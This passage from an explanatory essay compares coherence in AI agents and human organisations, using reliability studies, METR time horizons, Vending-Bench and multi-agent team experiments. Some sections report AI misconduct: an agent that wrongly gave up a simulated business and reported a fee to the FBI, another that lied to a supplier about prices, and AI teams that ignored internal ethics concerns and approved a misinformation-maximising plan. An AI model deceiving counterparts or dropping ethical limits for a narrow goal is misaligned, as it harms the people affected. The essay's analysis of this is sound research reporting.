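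The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half its tasks and gets 98 per cent of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 99 per cent, but it will complete 57 per cent of 100-step tasks instead of 37, because all its mistakes fall in the harder half.

### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha's team tested whether reliability stays constant during a task. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge.

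All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 15 turns without an error. If its accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most about 95 per cent per step, so it must have dropped after the near-perfect start. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, including smaller ones that were just as good at a single step.

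To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

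Self-conditioning can't reduce the chance of completing a task without mistakes, because it starts only after the first mistake. It matters for tasks that can still succeed after a mistake. An agent needs to be more careful after a mistake, but these models became less accurate.

Larger models were still less accurate when their history contained wrong answers, but reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. Hiding the history from models that didn't reason also helped, but telling them to check their work only partly solved the problem.

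Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single response. When one prompt listed many words whose values had to be added up, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much simpler than running a project, and Sinha's team considers success on this task necessary but not sufficient for success on real long tasks.

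### Time horizons

METR measures more realistic work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, currently six times each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

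To estimate it, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is the point where the same curve crosses 80 per cent, which is h divided by 4^(1/b).

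| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The figures up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), published before METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. The horizon also depends on which tasks are used. With its earlier, smaller task set, METR had estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes.

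In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80 per cent horizon. The latest readings can't determine the pace, because METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but doesn't consider them robust.

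The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent one. In February 2026, before the correction, METR's estimates for Opus 4.6 were about 14 hours 30 minutes at 50 per cent and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of nearly 14. If the model had made mistakes at a constant rate on equally hard tasks, the ratio would have been only about 3, as in the table of steps, so something besides length must explain many of the failures.

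In METR's tests, GPT-5 made six attempts at each task. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With an even chance of success on every task, it would have had the same result all six times on only about 3 per cent of them. This suggests that most of these tasks were either within GPT-5's abilities or beyond them.

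A time horizon mixes skill with persistence. A task may take a person eight hours because it has many connected steps, or because one step requires an idea that takes most of the day to find. METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. Its typical long task is something like debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault. Success on such tasks requires persistence, but a longer horizon doesn't show how much of the improvement came from persistence.

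Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can work unsupervised either. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, and agents do worse when tasks are messier or when METR judges the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Running a vending machine

One way to test persistence more directly is to make every step easy and the task very long. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) does this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. Each model did five runs of up to 2,000 messages each, and its score was the value of its money and goods at the end of a run.

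| Player | Average score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One person, playing once | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model beat the human player on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The human played only one game, so we can't tell how much people's results vary. The player thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they played, but nobody tested this.

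The collapses often began with the same misunderstanding. The agent read the expected delivery date in an email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person could have checked again later, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the daily $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the program reminded it to continue, it replied that the business no longer existed.

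Nearly all of those mistakes followed from the false belief that the business had failed, so a reader of the transcript would find them closely related. Another run of the same model, however, made good profits.

Running out of memory doesn't explain the collapses. The agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but models often kept selling for weeks after this window filled. Across models, the day the window filled had almost no correlation with the day sales stopped (0.167). In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, a larger window made results worse.

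Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* makes the company's original test harder by extending the business to a full year and adding dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. It also gives agents better tools for notes and reminders, and scores them only on their final bank balance.

GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs. Claude Opus 5 made $11,182 ± $2,094. Among the top ten models, this margin ranges from 5 to 19 per cent of the average and isn't clearly related to rank. Andon Labs doesn't define the margin. If it is the standard error of the average, individual runs vary more than twice as much. The rule changes also prevent a direct comparison with the 2025 results. Still, running the business profitably for a year is a large improvement on giving up within weeks.

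The company reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas in the original test tool use declined over time. This is perhaps the clearest sign that persistence itself has improved. But the best models also find better prices, so their scores depend partly on bargaining. *AutoVend* (2026), a paper on a newer test of the same kind, points out that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

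Newer models don't always do better. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 over six runs, less than Opus 5. Andon Labs also fits a line through its record-holders, which has to rise because each record is higher than the last. Models still have plenty of room to improve. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year.

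### Keeping to the assigned goal

An agent can keep working on a long task while its goal changes. Researchers call this failure of goal stability goal drift. They can test for it by giving an agent a goal, pressuring it to do something else, and checking whether its later actions still serve the original goal. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) developed such a test for language-model agents. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) builds on their code and argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

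More capable agents could drift less or more. An agent that remembers its instructions better should keep to them more easily. But an agent that is good at picking up cues from its context may also pick up the wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues cite research in which larger models' personalities shifted more during long conversations, although a change in personality isn't necessarily a change in goals.

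Agents running the vending machine have shown both stable and unstable goals. The agent that reported its fee to the FBI had stopped trying to make money. The newer agents' misconduct often serves the assigned goal. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose.

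Unlike an agent that loses track of its task, this one was still pursuing its goal after 200 days, by dishonest means. Its instructions said that only the final bank balance counted. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors become less consistent as they take more actions, and predicted that future failures would look like accidents, but they made an exception for badly specified goals. An instruction to maximise profit that leaves out honesty seems to fall under that exception. However, Andon Labs chose these examples because they were interesting, so they can't show how common such behaviour is. Deception also isn't necessary for a high score, since the company reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied.

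### Succeeding every time

An agent can also have a good average score but poor cross-sample consistency. A customer may care less about whether the agent handles 80 per cent of refunds correctly than about whether it will handle the same refund correctly tomorrow.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study from Princeton whose senior author is Arvind Narayanan, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. They attempted each task five times under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is

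(2p − 1)²,

averaged over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04.

Outcome consistency was modest for every model, and even the newest models hadn't reliably improved on both τ-bench and GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. A broader reliability score, which also covers how well agents cope with changed conditions and judge their own chances of success, rose only a little over two years, while accuracy rose a lot. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

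Some parts of reliability did improve. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Most models also handled tool failures well. But many still did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The latest models were usually somewhat less affected by rewording.

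Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between attempts. Another possible explanation is that the formula can give a weak model a high consistency score because it nearly always fails. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five at every task scores 0.36, while one that succeeds on three in five scores only 0.04. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare models on tasks where their success rates are similar.

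The study is also limited to two benchmarks and, for each, one way of connecting the models to their tools. The researchers removed deliberate randomness from the models' answers where they could, which may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

Its results are compatible with METR's rising horizons. Suppose one model completes every one-hour task on half its attempts, and its successor does the same with two-hour tasks. The 50 per cent horizon has doubled, but neither model can be relied on to repeat a success. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50 and 80 per cent, which are similar to each other.

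Long-horizon coherence has risen steeply with capability, though part of the measured rise is due to greater skill. Cross-sample consistency has lagged well behind accuracy, and larger models are sometimes less consistent. The evidence doesn't yet establish a trend in goal stability.

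## Observations of organisations as they grow

Unlike an AI agent running a simulated vending machine, a company has to keep many people working on the same thing, and researchers can ask those people what they think they are doing. A proper test of the remark about Google would follow a company from its founders to its thousandth employee and measure each kind of coherence along the way. No study appears to have done this, but economists and management researchers have models and data for several of these kinds separately.

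### More pairs than anyone can connect

A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten founders form 45 pairs and 1,000 employees form 499,500, so a hundred times as many people form 11,100 times as many pairs. If every pair needs one minute of conversation a week, each person spends nine minutes a week talking in the company of ten and nearly 17 hours in the company of 1,000. At 2,401 people, these conversations would fill everyone's entire 40-hour week.

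Companies avoid this by making sure that most pairs never need to talk. Suppose the 1,000 employees work in teams of ten, each with a leader. The 100 leaders meet in groups of ten, and the ten heads of those groups meet as well. The number of pairs that talk is then

100 × 45 + 10 × 45 + 45 = 4,995,

which is 1 per cent of the total.

This makes coordination practical, but some improvements depend on the other 99 per cent. The person scrapping laptops and the person buying them are probably in different teams, and nobody above them thinks about laptops. Integration can therefore fall even if every employee acts sensibly. How far it falls depends on whether we count the cost of finding the improvements. If finding £3,000 worth of spare laptops would take £5,000 of staff time, the company loses nothing by not looking for them.

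The closest thing to a measurement of integration compares the value of companies that have several lines of business with what those lines would be worth as separate firms. *Diversification's Effect on Firm Value* (Berger and Ofek, 1995) found that the stock market valued such American companies at about 13 to 15 per cent less than the sum of their parts. But *Explaining the Diversification Discount* (Campa and Kedia, 2002) found that many of these companies were already worth less before they diversified. After adjusting for this, it found a smaller gap, and in some estimates none. The comparison also involves splitting up a whole company, so it doesn't show the effect of smaller changes.

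*Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), a set of reading notes, reports considerable evidence that firms of very different sizes in the same industry are about equally efficient. This evidence doesn't show that large firms are worse organised. They might still waste more on poor coordination and make up for it by buying in bulk or employing specialists, which would leave their total efficiency about the same.

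Surveys of management practice suggest the opposite of the Google remark. In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) scored manufacturers from 1 to 5 on 18 practices, such as tracking performance and setting targets that fit together. In later surveys based on this work, larger firms generally score higher. Well-run firms are more likely to grow, so the scores don't establish that growth improves management, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that growth usually leaves a company disorganised.

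### What survives the chain of command

Whether one goal predicts what a company does depends partly on how well the people at the top can pass their goal down. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modelled this as control loss. He assumed that each subordinate carries out a fraction a of what their superior intends. In a company with n levels there are n − 1 hand-offs between the top and the shop floor, so the fraction of the top manager's intentions that survives is

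A = aⁿ⁻¹.

If 90 per cent survives each hand-off, 53 per cent is left after six.

The idea came partly from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed a story or a picture from one person to the next. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's description of one experiment, in which each person copied the previous person's drawing. After 18 copies, a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat.

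A company can lose control in this way and still become far more capable. Suppose every manager has five subordinates and 90 per cent of intentions survive each hand-off. A worker who does exactly what the top manager intends produces 3 units of value, and each worker costs 1.5 units, including a share of the managers' pay.

| Hand-offs | Workers | Intentions that survive | Equivalent number of fully directed workers | Profit |
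|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 125 | 73% | 91 | 86 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 59% | 1,845 | 848 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 53% | 8,304 | 1,474 |
| 7 | 78,125 | 48% | 37,367 | −5,087 |

Each new layer multiplies the workforce by 5 and the useful work by 4.5. The company with seven hand-offs wastes more than half its effort but still gets over four times as much done as the one with six. It stops growing because it loses money, not because it is too confused to act.

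A flatter company has fewer hand-offs. With 25 subordinates per manager, it takes only three hand-offs to reach 15,625 workers, and 73 per cent of intentions would survive if each hand-off still preserved 90 per cent. But a manager with 25 subordinates has less time for each of them, so each hand-off may preserve less. If it preserves less than 81 per cent (0.9²), the flatter company has less control than the taller one.

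Other economists have disputed the model. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn report that Calvo and Wellisz saw no limit on size if employees can't tell when someone is watching them. They reject this and go further than Williamson. From a simulation of an organisation whose communication quality changes over time, they conjecture that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even when nothing around it changes. A simulation can make this plausible but can't establish it for real companies. The model also treats every departure from a superior's intentions as a loss, although a worker who ignores a foolish instruction may be helping the company.

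Companies may have a size limit, but it isn't fixed. *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck's summary of a 2002 thesis, states that no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels of hierarchy at the time of his research. Walmart and Amazon now each employ more than a million people.

Surveys suggest that much of the loss happens near the top. Donald Sull of MIT and his colleagues asked managers to list their company's strategic priorities and compared the answers with the official list. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *No One Knows Your Strategy*, only 28 per cent of the executives and middle managers responsible for strategy in 124 organisations could name three of the priorities. Fortune (2015) described an earlier survey of more than 11,000 senior managers, in which about a third could name the top three.

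In the typical company in the later survey, 51 per cent of the top team could name the priorities, but only 22 per cent of their direct reports could, and the share fell more gradually at lower levels. This differs from Williamson's simple version, in which every hand-off loses the same fraction. The researchers suggest that members of the top team hear the discussions about the whole company, while their subordinates mainly see their own department.

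One technology company in the study, with over 10,000 employees, also had a problem with say-do agreement. In its own staff survey, 97 per cent of senior leaders said they clearly understood the company's priorities. When the researchers asked the same people to list them, a quarter could name three of the five and a third couldn't name any. Two of the 11 members of the top team got none right in five attempts.

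These numbers don't show that the problem grows with size, because neither account compares small companies with large ones. Perhaps a third of the people in a ten-person firm would fail too. Knowing a list of priorities is also different from acting on them. A warehouse manager who has never heard of "operational excellence" may still ship every parcel on time.

### Goals that take turns

Even when everyone knows the goals, the goals may conflict. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (Cyert and March, 1963) describes a company as a coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their differences. One way they cope is by attending to their goals in turn. For example, factory managers want long runs of a single product, while the sales team wants quick special orders. When customers complain, the company accepts special orders, and when costs rise, it goes back to long runs.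 It may never compare the two goals, because they are rarely urgent at the same time.

An observer who watched this company for a month could predict most of what it did from one simple goal. Over a year, the observer would need two goals and a rule for when each applies. The company's goal stability is low. If each switch between goals costs £50,000 and it switches four times a year, a permanent compromise that lost £120,000 in sales would save it £80,000. But to reach a compromise, the company would need to have the argument it avoids by switching.

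*Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* gives a more general reason to expect such behaviour. A person usually avoids doing both X and Y when they know that X undercuts Y, but in an organisation one department may choose X while another chooses Y. An organisation's goals can also change quickly when power shifts between departments or when outsiders apply pressure. People are less unified than the essay suggests, since many pay for gym memberships they don't use. But the essay also identifies that departments may have different interests as well as different information, which has no close parallel in a person.

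### Consistent members and inconsistent groups

Different interests can also make a group's preferences circular, as with the three managers who voted for A over B, B over C and C over A. If project A has the funding, majorities will vote to switch to C, then to B, then back to A, spending £10,000 each time. The company is then £30,000 poorer and back where it started, even though every manager voted according to their own ranking. This is called a Condorcet cycle.

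Real committees rarely cycle through the options like this, because they usually stop after a fixed number of votes. The outcome then depends on the order in which they vote on the options.

| Opening vote | Winner | Final vote | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

When a group's preferences among three projects are circular, whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three chosen. The minutes will still show clear decisions, so an outsider who reads only the final choices may not notice the circularity.

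Adding people makes cycles slightly more likely, but adding options raises the chance much more. Three managers can rank three projects in 6³ = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a cycle is 5.6 per cent. For a very large group ranking three projects, it rises only to about 8.8 per cent. But if the large group has ten options, there is about a 49 per cent chance that no option beats all the others. A growing company usually acquires more options as well as more managers.

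Managers' rankings aren't random, though, and some kinds of agreement prevent cycles. If the options differ only in cost, and each manager prefers options closer to their own ideal budget, majority voting among an odd number of managers never produces a cycle. Cycles are more likely when the options differ in several unrelated ways.

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. Suppose three directors agree that they should launch a product only if it is safe and will sell.

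| Director | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board can hold that a product is safe, that it will sell, that these two things are enough to justify a launch, and that it shouldn't launch, even though each director's views are consistent. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that changing the voting rule can't solve it in general. No rule can guarantee consistent judgements if it has to accept any consistent views the members hold, treat all members alike and treat all questions alike.

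The board can avoid this problem by giving up one of these conditions. It can vote only on safety and sales, and then launch a product that two of its three directors oppose. Or it can vote only on the launch, and have no agreed reason for its decision.

Averaging probabilities avoids the contradiction, because if each director's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100 per cent, so do the averages. But large organisations often give different questions to different departments. If sales puts the chance of rising demand at 60 per cent and finance puts the chance of flat or falling demand at 50 per cent, the company's probabilities add up to 110 per cent, and it has the same problem as Ben with his two tickets.

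Small groups that discuss a problem often do better than individuals. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) reviews the experiments. In a well-known test of the conjunction effect, about 58 per cent of people who answered alone wrongly judged a conjunction more likely than one of its parts, compared with about 26 per cent of groups of three. One person who sees the answer can explain it to the rest. If 42 per cent of people see it, the chance that at least one of three does is about 80 per cent (1 − 0.58³), close to the 74 per cent of groups that got it right.

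This works when a problem has an answer that people recognise once they hear it. Choosing between a new warehouse and a new app may not have one. Nor can 1,000 employees talk everything through together. The experiments are therefore good evidence that committees can be more coherent than their members, but they don't show that large companies are more coherent than small ones. (Ant colonies gain consistency by a different route, since most of their scouts never compare the options.)

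### Work that outlasts the staff

Large organisations have their clearest advantage in long-horizon coherence. A company that loses a fifth of its staff each year and takes ten years to dig a railway tunnel will finish it with only 11 per cent of its original staff (0.8¹⁰). Plans, contracts and job descriptions let newcomers take over work that others began. A firm of ten people can write plans too, but it may lose the only person who understands them.

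Large organisations also last longer. Dunne, Roberts and Samuelson (1989) found in *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants* that failure rates fell with both the size and the age of a plant. But a large firm can survive a mistake that would bankrupt a small one, so survival is partly a measure of how much incoherence an organisation can withstand.

Survival does not require a stable goal either. Nokia began as a Finnish pulp mill in 1865, later made rubber boots and mobile phones, and now mostly makes network equipment. It might not exist today if it had kept to its original purpose.

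### Size, age or variety

Google has grown, aged and diversified since it had ten employees, so comparing the company then and now can't show which of these changes made it less coherent. The changes don't have to happen together. A bakery chain may grow to a thousand shops and still sell only bread, and a family firm of forty people may repair violins and rent out tractors.

Adding workers increases control loss, because it requires either more layers of management or more subordinates per manager. It has less effect on integration if the parts of the organisation don't depend on each other, like two bakeries in different towns. Low goal-directedness is more likely to come from variety than from headcount, since each unrelated business adds a purpose that doesn't help predict what the others will do. Variety also adds options that differ in many ways, which makes voting cycles more likely.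 Age might lower integration because organisations accumulate rules and projects that nobody has reviewed, but it also gives people time to learn how to work together.

Canbäck claims that no firm has competed successfully for an extended period in several markets with a diverse range of products. This seems too strong, because General Electric sold both light bulbs and jet engines for decades. The doubts about the diversification discount are another reason for caution. A better test would compare companies of the same size and age that run different numbers of businesses, using a measure more closely tied to integration than share price is.

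### Divisions, rules and prices

Growing companies try to recover the coherence they have lost, and each remedy affects different properties. A company can split itself into divisions that each have their own factory, sales team and profit target. Instructions then start with the head of the division. If that person is three hand-offs from the shop floor, 73 per cent of their intentions survive, compared with 53 per cent over six hand-offs. But the divisions may now compete for the same customers or each build their own version of the same software. *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* reports that studies of whether the divisional form succeeds are inconclusive. It also reports that General Motors, a main example of the form, has had difficulties since the 1940s that may come from its rigid structure.

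Written rules bypass the chain of command, because everyone can read the same text. They mostly improve cross-sample consistency. With a written refund policy, two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer from different clerks. Rules work badly in cases their authors didn't foresee.

Internal prices address the laptop problem. Suppose one department would pay £10 to dispose of an old laptop, and another is about to spend £400 on a new one when an old one would do. If they can trade at £100, the seller is £110 better off and the buyer saves £300, so the company gains £410 without any senior manager having to know about it. The two departments also stop valuing the same laptop differently. Prices help less when one department's work benefits others it can't charge.

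Someone with the final say can end a voting cycle if their own preferences are consistent. Dosi and Marengo, in *The dynamics of organizational structures and performances under diverging distributions of knowledge*, simulated a boss who divides a set of linked decisions among subordinates. Everyone in the model, including the boss, has a partly mistaken ranking of the possible plans. The boss did well by giving each subordinate very few decisions, even when the subordinate knew about more, and by overruling some of their choices. This combination coordinated the work and helped the boss learn from the subordinates.

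A leader may help even without knowing more than anyone else. *The Dual Challenge of Search and Coordination for Organizational Adaptation* (Koçak, Levinthal and Puranam, 2023) describes simulated groups whose members learn by trial and error, while the result of each person's choice depends on everyone else's. Members who never shared their beliefs tended to settle too early on whatever had worked for them. In flat teams, where everyone influenced everyone else, members kept trying new things and struggled to settle even on a good combination they had already tried. A leader whose beliefs carried more weight made the others' choices less erratic, so the team reached a satisfactory result sooner, though not always the best one.

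*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates other remedies for companies with 3 to 11 levels, including mentoring and a second chain of command. If two independent chains each have a 53 per cent chance of delivering a message intact, the chance that at least one does is 78 per cent, though someone at the bottom then has to work out which version is right.

| Remedy | Mainly improves | Main weakness |
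|---|---|---|
| Divisions | Goal-directedness within each division | Missed improvements that cross divisions |
| Written rules | Cross-sample consistency | Unforeseen cases |
| Internal prices | Integration and preference coherence | Benefits that nobody can charge for |
| One person with the final say | Preference coherence | Dependence on that person's judgement |

### Teams of AI agents

Experimenters can enlarge a small group of AI agents, reorganise it and have it repeat the same work, which they can't do with an organisation of 1,000 people.

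Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 parts each. They compared the results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of the work can proceed in parallel, s workers can finish it at most

S = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

times as fast as one. For five agents, the limit is 3.6 times as fast when 90 per cent of the work is parallel, 1.7 times when half is, and 1.2 times when a fifth is.

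The teams gained most on the highly parallel projects and almost nothing on those where each part depended on others, even though the researchers had assigned the parts in advance and the agents had little to negotiate. On the highly parallel projects, the teams fell significantly short of the maximum possible speed-up. The shortfall came mainly from teams built on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short. The ratio of actual to possible speed-up is close to a direct measure of integration. A team of five that worked 2.5 times as fast as one agent, when the maximum was 3.6, would score about 70 per cent.

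*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, each coordinated differently, on six benchmarks with up to nine models. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In centralised teams, one agent assigned and checked the work. In decentralised teams, the agents discussed the work among themselves. Hybrid teams did both. The paper reports each team's result as a percentage better or worse than a single agent's.

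| Task | Success of a single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Computer administration | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |
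| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news, but making an object in Minecraft is not. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory.

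Kim's team concludes that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The table fits this, but six benchmarks are too few to establish a threshold, and adding agents helped little on two of the three benchmarks below it. Each team of agents also had to share the computing budget of a single agent, like part-timers splitting one full-time job, whereas a growing company adds working hours. The experiment therefore measures well how much coordination hurts performance, but understates what a team could do with more resources.

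Checking each other's work helped the agents less than one might expect from the paper's estimate, based on their transcripts, that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. The teams' task failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

A team can also become better at its assigned goal while dropping its members' other commitments. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where profit conflicted with the ethical guidelines that Anthropic trains its models to follow. One of the researchers was Sohl-Dickstein, who had wondered in 2023 whether organisations are more coherent than individuals. In ten of the tasks, an AI consultancy wrote a business proposal, such as a plan for a regional bank to earn more from its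 loans. In the other two, a team wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents did. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 out of 1 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the gap in the automatic scores.

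The transcripts show how this happened. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, did them without considering the ethics of the whole plan. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the news task, one agent wrote a plan that maximised misinformation, and a second agent approved it even though it had built a more balanced system itself.

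In one sense these teams were more goal-directed than a single agent, because the business goal alone predicted more of what they did. But they were poorly integrated, because some agents in the company had noticed the problem and the company made no use of what they knew.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and several structures, and found that neither size nor structure strongly affected the gap in ethics. The model mattered more. With Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared for the consultancy (from 0.48 to 0.05) and the sepsis task (from 0.15 to 0.01), but stayed at 0.14 for news recommendations. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.
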